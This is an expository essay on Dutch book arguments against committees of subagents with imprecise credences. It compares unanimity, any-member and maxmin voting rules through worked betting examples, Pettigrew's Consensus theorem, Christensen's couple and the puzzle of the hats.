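# Dutch books against committees of disagreeing subagents

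## Committees, bets and two voting rules

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Since Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, philosophers have used Dutch books to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The standard argument concerns a single bettor with one set of opinions.

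Many agents have to act without settling on a single set of probabilities. A company's directors may disagree about the odds of winning a lawsuit, but the company still has to settle or fight. A person may have so little evidence that several opinions seem equally defensible, but she still has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Either agent can be treated as a committee of subagents, each with its own coherent probabilities and its own evaluation of bets, whose choices are combined by a voting rule. If the committee bets only when every subagent approves, it can turn down a sure gain. If it bets whenever any subagent approves, it can accept a sure loss. People disagree about how bad each of these failings is, and about whether the subagents could avoid both by making deals with one another.

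### Credence, expected value and the ordinary Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A probability function assigns a credence to every proposition under consideration and obeys three laws: no credence is below 0; a logical truth has credence 1; and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The credences in H and not-H therefore add up to 1. De Finetti called credences that do not allow a Dutch book "coherent", and these are the credences that obey the three laws.

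An agent's prior is its probability function before it receives new evidence. When the agent learns E, the orthodox rule sets its new credence in H to its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of someone about to run an experiment. Her credence is 0.5 in a hypothesis, 0.2 in a particular result, and 0.18 in both being true. If she sees the result, her credence in the hypothesis rises to 0.18/0.2, or 0.9.

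A bet pays or costs an agent some amount, depending on whether a proposition is true. Its expected value is the average of the possible gains and losses, weighted by the agent's credences. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes an agent with credence 0.2 in rain who is offered a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not. The expected value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80, so the agent accepts. This assumes that the agent values money linearly, so that each additional dollar is worth as much to it as the last.

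Suppose a ticket pays $1 if H is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence 0.6 in H expects to break even if it buys the ticket for 60 cents. Credences therefore correspond to prices, and incoherent credences can lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, suppose a bettor has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a $1 ticket on either outcome, so a bookmaker sells her both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for a total of 80 cents, and she would have owed $1, again losing 20 cents.

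The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, case by case, that a similar recipe exists for every breach of the three laws. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if an agent's betting odds obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees it a loss. The converse matters as much as the theorem, because without it a bettor who revised her credences to obey the laws might still be open to a sure loss.

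An incoherent bettor is exposed to a sure loss in a way that a coherent bettor is not. This doesn't mean she will go bankrupt, since she may never meet a clever enough bookmaker and can always decline to bet. The argument also assumes that she has one price for each ticket, at which she would as happily buy as sell. Halpern (2018) points out in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that bid and ask prices in the stock market need not be equal. An agent that quotes a low price for buying and a higher one for selling has not posted the single fair price that the bookmaker needs, and a committee may well be such an agent.

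### One agent pictured as a committee

A sharp credence in a proposition is a single number, while an imprecise credence is a set or range of numbers. The best-known example in favour of imprecise credences comes from Elga, who himself thinks that rationality requires sharp ones. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing in the evidence seems to favour a credence of 0.54 that the next item will be toothpaste over one of 0.18 or 0.91. Many philosophers conclude that no single number is right, and that an onlooker's credence should be something like a range from 0.1 to 0.8.

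The usual formal model replaces the single probability function with a set of them. Each function assigns precise probabilities, and the agent believes what all of them agree on. If every function gives snow in London a higher probability on New Year's Day than on Midsummer's Day, the agent is more confident of snow on New Year's Day. If the functions disagree over whether the probability of snow on New Year's Day is above 0.3, it is indeterminate whether the agent's credence is above 0.3.

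According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher James Joyce reads the set as a committee whose members each hold one of the functions, an idea he credits to Elga; Richard Bradley calls the members "avatars". Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, describes a version of this view that she goes on to attack, in which the committee "decides by unanimous vote" both what the agent believes and what it must do. Isaac Levi, an early defender of imprecise credences, gave a reason to take the comparison seriously. A group whose members disagree has no single opinion, and averaging their numbers would hide the disagreement. Levi argued that one person can be in conflict in the same way.

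A set of probability functions need not represent a committee whose members have interests of their own, however. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, offers a reading with no members at all. If Sarah's credences are imprecise, then on his view the phrase "Sarah's credence function" is vague, much as "tall" is, and the functions in the set are the admissible ways of making the phrase exact. Sarah has one credence in rain, but it is indeterminate which number it is. On another reading, the set records how precisely Sarah, or someone questioning her, has identified an opinion that may itself be definite.

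Which arguments carry over depends on the reading. Directors have salaries, shares and reputations, and they can bet against each other, sign contracts and resign. The admissible ways of making a vague phrase exact can do none of this, and whatever Sarah wins, she wins only once. So an argument that subagents would gain by trading with each other applies far more readily to a board of directors than to Sarah. Arguments about sure loss depend less on the reading, because they require only a set of probability functions and a rule that turns the set into a choice.

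### The rules

E(X) is the amount a subagent expects to gain if the committee adds the bet X to what it already holds. Each subagent has its own E(X), and the rules differ in which of these values count.

- Unanimity rule: accept X if the lowest E(X) among the subagents is above zero; otherwise keep the current holding.
- Any-member rule: accept X if the highest E(X) among the subagents is above zero.
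- Maxmin rule: for each option, find the lowest expected value that any subagent gives it, and choose the option for which this figure is highest.

Under the unanimity rule, any one subagent can block a bet, while under the any-member rule, any one subagent can commit the committee to it. The any-member committee therefore refuses a bet only if no subagent expects to gain from it. A subagent that assigns a bet X the expected value E(X) assigns −E(X) to the opposite side, so the highest expected value of X among the subagents is above zero exactly when the lowest expected value of the opposite side is below zero. The any-member rule therefore accepts a bet exactly when at least one subagent would expect to lose by taking the opposite side.

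Philosophers more often discuss rules about what an agent may do than rules about what it will do. Roberts's Demanding rule allows an agent to choose an option only if it has the greatest expected value on every function in the set. When the functions disagree about a bet, Demanding forbids both accepting and refusing it, so Roberts sets the rule aside. The unanimity rule avoids this deadlock because it defaults to the current holding. Roberts's Permissive rule requires the greatest expected value on only one function, and Levi's theory, as Elga describes it, combines this test with further conditions. When the functions disagree, Permissive allows both accepting and refusing, so it does not determine what a committee will do. The unanimity rule settles this by always refusing the bet, and the any-member rule by always accepting it.

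Elga traces versions of the maxmin rule to Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) and to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). For a committee that holds nothing, refusing a bet is worth zero to every subagent. Under the maxmin rule, the committee therefore accepts the bet if its lowest expected value is above zero, as it does under the unanimity rule (ties aside). The two rules can lead to different choices when the committee already holds something.

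### Ann and Bob

A committee has two subagents, Ann and Bob. Ann has credence 0.2 in H and Bob has credence 0.8. Both value money linearly, so they differ only in how likely they think H is. The table lists four bets on H, with each subagent's expected value for each bet and what the committee does when offered that bet alone.

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false | Ann expects | Bob expects | Unanimity rule | Any-member rule |
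| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −$10 | +$15 | +$10 | −$5 | refuses | accepts |
| B | +$15 | −$10 | −$5 | +$10 | refuses | accepts |
| C | −$15 | +$10 | +$5 | −$10 | refuses | accepts |
| D | +$10 | −$15 | −$10 | +$5 | refuses | accepts |

Ann's figure for Bet A, for instance, is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 12 − 2 = 10. In every row one subagent expects to gain and the other expects to lose, so the committee refuses all four bets under the unanimity rule and accepts all four under the any-member rule.

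Bets A and B come from Elga, who uses them to argue that perfectly rational agents have sharp credences. Together they gain $5 whatever happens, since one wins $15 and the other loses $10. Bet C is the seller's side of Bet B, and Bet D is the seller's side of Bet A, so together C and D lose $5 whatever happens.

An agent with a sharp credence p in H expects to gain from A if p is below 0.6, from B if p is above 0.4, from C if p is below 0.4 and from D if p is above 0.6. Every value of p makes at least one of A and B attractive (between 0.4 and 0.6, both), and no value makes both C and D attractive. Ann alone would take A and C, and Bob alone would take B and D. Neither would pass up the sure $5 by refusing both A and B, or accept the sure loss by taking both C and D, so any such failure by the committee comes from how it combines their views.

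At least for bets on H, two subagents can represent the whole range of credences from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected value of such a bet is linear in the credence in H, so its highest and lowest values occur at Ann's and Bob's credences. Adding a subagent for every credence in between would not change any entry in the last two columns.

With the same figures, the maxmin and unanimity rules can lead to different choices when the committee already owns a bet. If it owns none, it refuses all four bets under the maxmin rule too, because each has a lowest expected value of −$5 or −$10, while refusing is worth zero. But suppose the committee already owns Bet A, perhaps as a gift, and is offered Bet B. Bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, which is Bob's figure, while A and B together are worth $5 to both Ann and Bob. Under the maxmin rule, the committee therefore takes Bet B. Under the unanimity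 rule, it refuses Bet B because only the change that B would make counts, and Ann expects that change to lose $5.

### A sure loss and a refused sure gain

Suppose a bookmaker offers the committee Bet C and then Bet D. Under the any-member rule, the committee accepts C on Ann's vote and D on Bob's, and it loses a net $5 whether H is true or false. This sure loss is a Dutch book in the full sense, because the committee's own rule approved each bet and the bookmaker gains the $5. The bookmaker can also repeat the offers, and a hundred rounds would cost the committee $500.

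Under the unanimity rule, a committee offered Bet A and then Bet B refuses A because Bob objects and B because Ann objects. Accepting both would have earned it $5 however the world turned out, so this is a refused sure gain. The committee has lost no money, and nobody has profited at its expense. After a hundred rounds of refusal it would have exactly as much money as before, but would have forgone $500.

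In each case, Ann and Bob would both have voted against what the committee did if the two bets had been offered as a package. Both expect to lose $5 from C and D together, so even the any-member rule would reject that package. Both expect to gain $5 from A and B together, so even the unanimity rule would accept that one. Anyone who thinks a rational agent never ends up with less, in every possible case, than it would have had by taking another available course must condemn both outcomes. Someone whose concern is exploitation, where a bookmaker profits from the agent's own choices, can object only to the any-member rule.

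## The any-member rule and the Dutch book against a group

Bets C and D follow a general pattern. Suppose one member of a committee has credence p in H and another has a higher credence, q. A bookie offers the committee slightly more than p dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. The first member expects a small gain from selling, so under the any-member rule the committee sells. The bookie then offers to sell the committee an identical ticket for slightly less than q dollars, and the committee buys it because the second member expects a small gain. If H is true, the bookie and the committee owe each other $1, and if H is false, neither owes anything. Either way, the bookie keeps the difference between the two prices, which is slightly less than q − p dollars.

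Ann's credence in H is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8, so the bookie could buy a $1 ticket on H from the committee for 21 cents, sell one back for 79 cents, and keep 58 cents. Bets C and D are the same kind of trade at better prices for the committee. In Bet C the committee sells a $25 ticket on H for $10, and in Bet D it buys a $25 ticket on H for $15. Ann values such a ticket at $5 and Bob values it at $20, a gap of $15. The bookie takes $5 of that gap for certain. The other $10 is the expected gain that leads the members to accept the bets, $5 for each, but the committee never collects it.

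The bookie only has to find a price at which the committee will sell and a higher one at which it will buy. He doesn't need an opinion about H or to know which member holds which credence. Each round lowers the committee's wealth by the same amount whether H is true or false, so Ann and Bob vote as they did before and he can repeat the trade. When only a few dollars remain, he can shrink the stakes so that the committee could still cover a losing bet. If the last dollars mattered more to Ann and Bob than the first, they would ask for better terms on large bets as the committee grew poorer. Small enough bets would still attract them both, so the committee would keep losing money, but more slowly.

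Pettigrew (2022), in the blog series *Should we agree?*, credits the Dutch book against two people who disagree to Ryder (1981), in *Consequences of a simple extension of the Dutch book argument*, and to Donald Gillies, who took it up in 1991. Darren Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, explains why it works on any such pair. Each person would willingly bet against the other and pay a bookie a little to arrange it, so the bookie's profit is part of a gain they could have expected from trading directly.

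### When a group is safe

A bookie can make a Dutch book against two people even if they have no opinions about the same proposition. In an example of Pettigrew's, one person has credence 0.6 that tomorrow will be rainy, and another has credence 0.8 that it will be both rainy and windy. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on rain from the first for 61 cents and sell a $1 ticket on rain with wind to the second for 79 cents, which puts him 18 cents ahead. If the day is rainy and windy, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it is rainy and calm, he collects a further dollar, and if it is dry, neither ticket pays.

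A group satisfies Pettigrew's condition, Consensus, when a single probability function matches every credence held by any member. He proves that a group is open to a sure loss if and only if it violates Consensus. A group can violate Consensus even when every pair of its members satisfies it. Suppose three people each have an opinion about only one horse in a three-horse race, a different horse for each person, and each gives that horse a credence of 0.2. Any two of them fit a probability function that gives the remaining horse 0.6, but no function fits all three, because one of the horses must win. A bookie who buys a $1 ticket from each of them for 21 cents pays 63 cents and collects a dollar.

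The proof treats all the members' credences, listed in a row, as the coordinates of a point in space. Each way the world could turn out also gives a point, with 1 in place of each credence in a true proposition and 0 in place of each credence in a false one. The weighted averages of these world points fill a region, and the group satisfies Consensus exactly when its own point lies in that region. If the group's point lies outside, a flat surface separates it from the region, and the tilt of that surface determines the bookie's stakes.

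For Ann and Bob, the group's point is (0.2, 0.8). The truth values are (1, 1) if H is true and (0, 0) if it is false, so the region is the diagonal line between those two points, and the group's point is off it. The bookie can have Ann sell a $25 ticket on H and Bob buy one. Together the two tickets are worth nothing whether H is true or false. But given their credences, Ann values the ticket she sells at $5 and Bob values the one he buys at $20, so the bookie can charge the group any total below $15 and still get both votes. Bets C and D charge it $5.

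The same mathematics yields a result about accuracy that doesn't involve bets. Pettigrew considers measures of accuracy that vary continuously with credence and by which anyone with a given credence expects it to score better than any other. If a group violates Consensus, its members could adopt credences that satisfy Consensus and have greater total accuracy however the world turns out. One such measure, the Brier score, penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). If H is true, Ann's penalty is 0.64 and Bob's is 0.04. If H is false, the penalties are swapped, so the total is 0.68 either way. If both moved to 0.5, each would have a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.5 whether or not H is true.

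Any shared credence between about 0.42 and 0.58 would also be certain to lower the total. Matthew Kopec had already argued in *We ought to agree* (2012) that a disagreeing group can always become more accurate by averaging its credences. Pettigrew found that Kopec's proof assumed convexity, a property that some of the measures lack, and replaced the proof with his own.

But Ann has a reason to compromise only if she cares about the total penalty. By her credences, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 raises her own expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.25, while Bob's move to 0.5 lowers his from 0.52 to 0.25. Two rival forecasters, each paid only for their own accuracy, would have no reason to accept the compromise.

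### Is anyone irrational?

Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, used the book against a pair to argue that openness to a sure loss need not be a fault. He imagines shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 25% and hers is 50%. A bookie bets him $1 to his $3 that it will rain, and then bets his wife $2 to her $2 that it will not. Each spouse considers the bet fair. If it rains, the bookie collects $3 from the husband and pays the wife $2, and if it stays dry, he pays the husband $1 and collects $2 from the wife. He makes $1 in either case. The argument runs as follows:

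1. If openness to a sure loss shows that a set of credences is irrational, it does so whether the credences belong to one person or to two.
2. A bookie can make a sure profit from any two people whose credences in the same proposition differ.
3. Two people can have different credences in a proposition without either of them, or the pair, being irrational.
4. Openness to a sure loss therefore does not show that a set of credences is irrational.

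Christensen was arguing against Dutch books that combine one person's bets at different times. His argument also bears on committees, because a committee under the any-member rule is in the same position as the couple.

The second premise follows arithmetically if both people will take any bet they consider favourable. The third is hard to deny when the two people are strangers, who may have seen different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently. The dispute is over the first. Rowbottom, whose 2013 reply Easwaran and Stern discuss in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, thinks that a couple with joint funds and every opportunity to talk would be irrational to keep making such bets. He discusses large investments with his own wife for this reason.

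Easwaran and Stern side mostly with Rowbottom. They think a group is under rational pressure to have coherent credences when its members share a goal and can coordinate. In their example, Christensen's couple goes into the shop to buy dinner. She is confident of sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he is confident of rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire. Their disagreement undermines their shared plan and wastes money whatever the weather. In the car park, where none of their plans depend on the rain, their disagreement loses them no money unless a clever bookie exploits it.

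Two of their political examples separate the conditions. Paul and Sheldon want the same party to win, but the law forbids Sheldon, who runs a political action committee, to coordinate strategy with Paul. If their separate bets on the stock market are certain to reduce the party's support, that is bad luck rather than irrationality. Paul and Nancy are free to talk but belong to opposing parties, and Nancy may be delighted when their combined actions hurt Paul's side. Gillies had likewise limited his argument to groups with a common purpose and good communication. Sharing money is therefore not enough to make two people one agent. For example, two business partners on separate continents may each have a company credit card but no way to reach each other.

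Most committees meet both conditions. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2015) describe the board of Acme Corp, which is considering an investment in an anvil factory that would gain $10,000 if the factory succeeded and lose $11,000 if it failed. Half the directors give it a 2/3 chance of success and half give it 1/3, and all of them care only about the company's expected profit. The optimists expect the investment to gain $3,000. Now suppose someone also offers Acme a contract that gains $10,000 if the factory fails and loses $11,000 if it succeeds. The pessimists expect this contract to gain $3,000. Under the any-member rule the board accepts both, and Acme loses $1,000 whether the factory succeeds or fails. The directors have the same goal and meet in the same room, so they lack the excuses Sheldon and Nancy had.

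It is tempting to reply that a well-informed committee would see the second bet coming. Bradley distinguishes the ordinary case from an "explicit" Dutch strategy, in which the bettor knows at every bet what all the other bets are. He thinks that only explicit strategies are a clear sign of irrationality, and that people who learn or forget things escape them by deferring. Someone who knows that her credence will soon rise because of new evidence should raise it now, and the first bet then no longer attracts her. But Ann and Bob do not defer to each other, and knowing about both bets does not help them:

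| Bets the committee takes | Ann expects | Bob expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| C only | +$5 | −$10 |
| D only | −$10 | +$5 |
| Both | −$5 | −$5 |

Ann decides whether the committee takes C, since Bob will never vote for it, and Bob decides whether it takes D. If Ann thinks Bob will vote for D, she expects to lose $10 without C and only $5 with it. If she thinks he won't, she expects to gain $5 from C. Either way she votes for C, and by the same reasoning Bob votes for D. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party expects to do better by making a particular choice, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when they both make it. Prisoner's dilemmas usually arise because people want different things, but Ann and Bob both want as much money as possible in the shared purse. Their dilemma arises because they disagree about H and either of them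 can accept a bet for the committee without the other's agreement.

The fault may therefore lie in the rule that lets each member commit the whole committee, rather than in their credences. Ann may be reasonable in holding 0.2 and Bob in holding 0.8, as Christensen's third premise allows. Easwaran and Stern would want more than a change of rule. They argue that people who plan together cannot foresee every choice each will face, so they need to agree in advance on what ratio of gain to loss is worth accepting, and that a credence function supplies this ratio. That is a good argument for Paul and his colleague Mitch, who work in different houses of Congress and have to act without consulting each other. It is weaker for a committee that meets before every bet, because such a committee can decide when a gain is worth the risk by setting one price for buying and a higher one for selling, without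 agreeing on a single credence.

### One bad sequence among many

Pettigrew rejects the sure-loss argument for Consensus for a different reason. A Dutch book shows that some credences lead to a bad result on one particular series of offers, but the same credences might do well enough on other series to make up for it. He proposes to judge credences by their payoff across all the decisions a person might face, weighting each decision by how likely the person is to face it. Drawing on work by Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein, he notes that on natural assumptions about these weights, the average payoff behaves exactly like one of the measures of accuracy described above, so his theorem applies again. If a group violates Consensus, its members could adopt credences that satisfy it and have a higher total average payoff whether the propositions turn out true or false.

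Suppose Ann and Bob are each offered a $1 ticket on H for themselves, at a price equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a dollar. A person with credence r buys whenever the price is below r. Averaged over all prices, she gains r − r²/2 dollars if H is true and loses r²/2 dollars if it is false. Ann gains 18 cents on average if H is true and loses 2 cents if it is false. Bob gains 48 cents or loses 32. Together they gain 66 cents or lose 34. If both had credence 0.5, they would together gain 75 cents or lose 25, which is 9 cents better in each case.

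Suppose the committee takes the same test, with one offer to buy a ticket and one to sell a ticket, each at its own random price. Under the any-member rule, it buys at any price below 80 cents and sells at any price above 20 cents, gaining an average of 16 cents whether H is true or false. It would do better with a single credence of 0.5, averaging 25 cents. Under the unanimity rule, it would buy only below 20 cents and sell only above 80, and would also average 16 cents. A bookie can use the any-member rule to bankrupt the committee, but when prices are random, the rule does as well on average as unanimity.

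This supports Pettigrew's complaint that we learn little from a single book about how a policy performs overall. It also shows how much the result depends on the weights. The calculation assumes that offers arrive regardless of how the committee votes, but a bookie who discovers that the committee will buy at 79 cents and sell at 21 will make those two offers repeatedly. Averages over random prices are therefore a poor guide for a committee whose trading habits are known, though a fair one in a large market where offers don't depend on its votes.

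Pettigrew also limits the scope of his replacement. Following Easwaran, he counts a group as irrational when it fails to use the best available means to its ends. Sworn enemies do not aim at their total payoff, so his argument gives them no reason to agree. A group whose members cannot communicate may be unable to reach agreement. In Pettigrew's example, Ada and Baz start with the same prior about two tosses of a fair coin. Ada will see only the first toss and Baz only the second, and they can't share what they see. They could guarantee agreement by ignoring their evidence, but each would then keep a credence of 0.5 in heads on each toss, for a total Brier penalty of 1. If each learns from the toss they see, they will disagree, but the total penalty falls to 0.5, so they should share a prior and then follow their evidence.

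### The puzzle of the hats

If members with a common prior can come to disagree just by observing different things, a bookie might be able to exploit a group that has done nothing wrong. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz tried to construct such a case, and their paper *The Puzzle of the Hats* (2010) explains why it fails.

Alice, Barbara and Carol each put on a hat in the dark. Each hat is black or white, decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. The three share a purse and want only to increase it, but each can bet from it on her own. Let "Mixed" be the proposition that the hats are not all the same colour. Six of the eight equally likely combinations are mixed, so in the dark everyone has credence 3/4 in Mixed. The bookie sells the group a ticket that pays $4 if Mixed is true, for the fair price of $3.

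Then the lights go on, and each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour. For her, whether Mixed is true now depends only on the colour of her own hat, so her credence in it drops to 1/2. The bookie offers to buy back one $4 ticket for $2, choosing at random if several players volunteer to sell. A player who sees a matching pair also considers this price fair. If she sells, the tickets cancel, and the bookie has made $1 for certain. He knew nothing that the players didn't, and the players had the same prior, the same goal and complete trust in one another's reasoning.

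The flaw is the assumption that Alice would sell. Suppose all three players plan to volunteer if they see a matching pair, and Alice sees one. If Mixed is true, Barbara and Carol each see one black hat and one white hat, so they know the ticket will pay and don't volunteer. Alice is the only volunteer, and the group receives $2 and pays out $4. If Mixed is false, Barbara and Carol also see matching pairs and volunteer, so the group makes $2 whether or not Alice does. Her offer therefore changes the result only when Mixed is true, and then the group loses $2. She expects the group to break even on average if she volunteers, and to gain $1 if she stays back while the others follow the plan. So the plan is not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can improve the result by changing only her own.

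Bovens and Rabinowicz also consider plans on which each player who sees a matching pair volunteers with some probability p. Volunteering is again worth nothing on average, while staying back is worth p(2 − p) dollars, which is positive unless p is zero. If nobody else volunteers, Alice gains nothing by volunteering, so the plan on which everyone stays back is an equilibrium. In *Bets on Hats* (2011), they correct this analysis by also allowing players to volunteer when they see different colours. This adds more equilibria, including one in which everybody always volunteers, because no single player can then prevent the sale. That plan is no longer an equilibrium if there is even the slightest chance that the others will fail to act as planned. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the bookie cannot count on finding the seller he needs to make a Dutch book.

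The result doesn't depend on the price being exactly fair. If the bookie offered $2.10 instead of $2, Alice would expect a small gain from selling when nobody else would, so everyone staying silent would no longer be an equilibrium. But in the equilibrium where all three follow the same plan, each player who sees a matching pair volunteers only about 5% of the time, and the bookie finds a seller in about 7% of games.

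The puzzle also shows that the price at which someone will bet can differ from her credence. Suppose that everyone who sees a matching pair volunteers. Alice is certain to make the sale if Mixed is true, because she is the only volunteer, but has only a 1/3 chance if it is false. Making the sale should therefore raise her credence in Mixed from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3), or 3/4, so a $4 ticket is worth $3 to her rather than $2. She should set her price using 3/4 because the sale is itself evidence about Mixed. Ramsey had noticed that proposing a bet could change a person's opinion. A bookie's offer may suggest that he knows something, and a bet on giving up smoking may strengthen the smoker's resolve.

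None of this protects Ann and Bob from the Dutch book. Their credences are common knowledge, and neither has private evidence about H, so neither learns anything when the other accepts a bet. Only Ann wants to take C and only Bob wants to take D, so neither can leave their bet to someone else. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise say that the Dutch book against Christensen's couple still works where only one person would take the second bet. Adding members who think like Ann would not change this. One of them might stay silent because another was going to vote for C, but they would not all stay silent as long as each expects the committee to gain from C.

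### Repairing the rule

A Dutch book against a committee shows that something needs to change, but not what. Bovens and Rabinowicz illustrate this with a mistaken principle that everyone should have credence 0.9 in a logical truth. A bookie can exploit someone who violates the principle by having credence 0.95, but that is no reason to adopt 0.9. Similarly, the book against Ann and Bob doesn't prove that they must agree, because they could keep their credences and change the voting rule.

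The committee could vote on bundles instead, since it would decline C and D as a package. This works when offers arrive together or can be held for a single vote. It fails if the bookie offers D only after the committee has accepted C, because the choice is then between keeping C alone and holding both. Bob expects C alone to lose $10 and both together to lose $5, so he votes for D.

The committee could instead refuse any bet that would leave it worse off, whatever happens, than it was at the start. The comparison has to be with the start because holding both bets is not worse in every case than holding C alone. If H is true, Bet D reduces the loss from $15 to $5. Under this rule the committee accepts C on Monday and refuses D on Tuesday. But a small change to Bet D can defeat the rule. Suppose the bookie adds a free lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $6. The two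 bets together then leave the committee $1 ahead if the ticket wins and $5 behind otherwise. The committee is no longer certain to lose, so it accepts, although both members expect it to lose almost exactly $5.

Under a stricter test, the committee accepts a bet only if at least one member expects all the bets so far, including the new one, to make money overall. Bet C passes because Ann expects to gain $5. Bet D fails with or without the lottery ticket, because both members expect to lose money overall. No sure loss can pass this test, since nobody can expect a gain from a portfolio that loses in every case.

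The bookie can still get the committee to accept both C and D by offering a larger bet between them. Once the committee has accepted C, he offers a bet three times the size of D, which wins $30 if H is true and loses $45 if it is false. Bob expects C and the large bet together to gain $5, so the committee accepts. The bookie then offers D itself, which the committee also accepts because it raises Bob's expected total to $10. The committee now stands to win $25 if H is true and lose $50 if it is false. With only the large bet, it would have stood to win $30 or lose $45, so it is again $5 worse off either way.

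The any-member rule goes wrong because a different member can endorse each choice. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper's *Justifiable preferences* (2011) develops the formal theory of choices that need the support of only one prior from a set. Such choices can form a cycle in which no single prior supports every step. For example, Ann's prior supports taking C rather than nothing, Bob's supports holding both C and D rather than C alone, and both priors support holding nothing rather than C and D.

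To close the gap, the committee can take away a member's vote once it accepts a bet that the member did not approve. Once it accepts C, Bob loses his vote, and Ann refuses both the large bet and D. This works for a committee of any size. Any member who still has a vote at the end approved every accepted bet and, ties aside, expected to lose from every refused one. The committee has therefore made the same choices that this member would have made alone, and no other selection from the same offers would have been better in every case.

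The drawback is that the order of the offers decides whose opinion prevails. If D comes first, Ann loses her vote and Bob makes the committee's decisions from then on. A bookie who controls the order can choose which of them decides, though he can no longer be certain of making money from that person.

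## Why the unanimity rule avoids sure loss, even when the committee learns

A simpler way to stop the bookie is to give every member a veto. Under the unanimity rule, Ann has approved every bet the committee accepts. Her credences are coherent, and bets that a coherent person approves one by one cannot add up to a Dutch book.

### With fixed credences

Suppose the committee accepts two bets, X and Y. Ann approved both, so by her credences E(X) and E(Y) are both above zero. Expected values add up, whether or not the bets concern the same event: E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y). Ann therefore expects to gain from the two bets together, and the same is true for any finite number of bets. The expected value of a set of bets is an average of its payoffs in the possible cases, so a set that lost money in every case would have an expected value below zero. The accepted bets must therefore make money in at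 least one case that Ann thinks possible. The same reasoning rules out a set of bets that could lose money but could never make any.

The committee buys a $1 ticket on H only below Ann's price of 20 cents and sells one only above Bob's price of 80. It would therefore refuse to sell at 21 cents or buy at 79, the two trades that earned the bookie 58 cents from the any-member committee. To get it to accept both trades, he would have to buy for more than 80 cents and sell for less than 20, losing over 60 cents whatever happened.

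The proof relies only on Ann. It would still work if Bob's credences were incoherent, or if the committee had a hundred other members with wild opinions, because every bet the committee accepts would still need Ann's approval. But the same person has to hold the veto throughout. Suppose Ann alone sits on the committee on Monday and Bob alone on Tuesday. Each day's vote is unanimous, but the committee sells a ticket on H for 21 cents on Monday and buys one for 79 cents on Tuesday, so it loses 58 cents whether or not H is true.

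### When evidence arrives between bets

Ann may approve a bet on Tuesday that she would have vetoed on Monday because she has learned something since, and a bookie might hope to exploit the change. Suppose an expert will give her opinion of H on Tuesday morning. Ann and Bob agree that the expert has an 80% chance of endorsing H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement would raise Ann's credence in H from 0.2 to 0.5 and Bob's from 0.8 to about 0.94. A rejection would lower Ann's to about 0.06 and Bob's to 0.5.

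On Monday the committee refuses both Bet A and Bet B. If the expert then endorses H, both members expect to gain from Bet B, which wins if H is true. If the expert rejects H, both expect to gain from Bet A, which wins if H is false. Suppose the bookie plans to offer whichever bet the committee will then accept. Ann's credence that the expert will endorse H is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. She will expect to gain $2.50 from Bet B if the expert endorses H, and about $13.53 from Bet A otherwise. So on Monday she values Tuesday's trading at 0.32 × 2.50 + 0.68 × 13.53, or $10.

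She also gets $10 by averaging the committee's gain or loss over the four combinations of whether H is true and what the expert thinks. The two results agree because of the law of iterated expectations. If someone updates by Bayes' rule, her expected value for anything today equals the average of the expected values she might have tomorrow.

The no-sure-loss result for a learning committee follows from this law. Let X be a bet that the bookie offers at some stage, and let I be everything the members know by then. Ann approves X only if E(X | I), her expected value for the bet given I, is above zero. So, given I, she expects a gain from the offer if the committee accepts it and nothing if the committee refuses. By the law of iterated expectations, her expected gain from the offer at the outset is the average of these later expectations over everything she might learn. That average is positive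 if she thinks there is any chance the committee will accept, and zero otherwise. Her expected total over all the offers is therefore positive, or zero if she is certain the committee will refuse them all. So even if the bookie adapts each offer to the latest evidence and the committee's earlier votes, he cannot guarantee that the committee loses money.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that Ann updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that she and Bob will both have a credence of 0.9 in H by Tuesday, whatever they learn. The bookie buys a $1 ticket on H from them for 81 cents on Monday and sells one back for 89 cents on Tuesday, so they lose 8 cents for certain. One member who follows Bayes' rule is enough to prevent this. If Bob does, his credence cannot be certain to rise above 0.8, so there must be some evidence on which he would veto Tuesday's purchase.

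To avoid sure loss, accepting a bet must also not change how likely the event is. Ann and Bob may both think they will finish the company's accounts tonight, and so accept a bet that they will. If haggling over the terms takes up the whole evening, they are bound to lose. They can avoid this by asking how likely they are to finish if they accept the bet.

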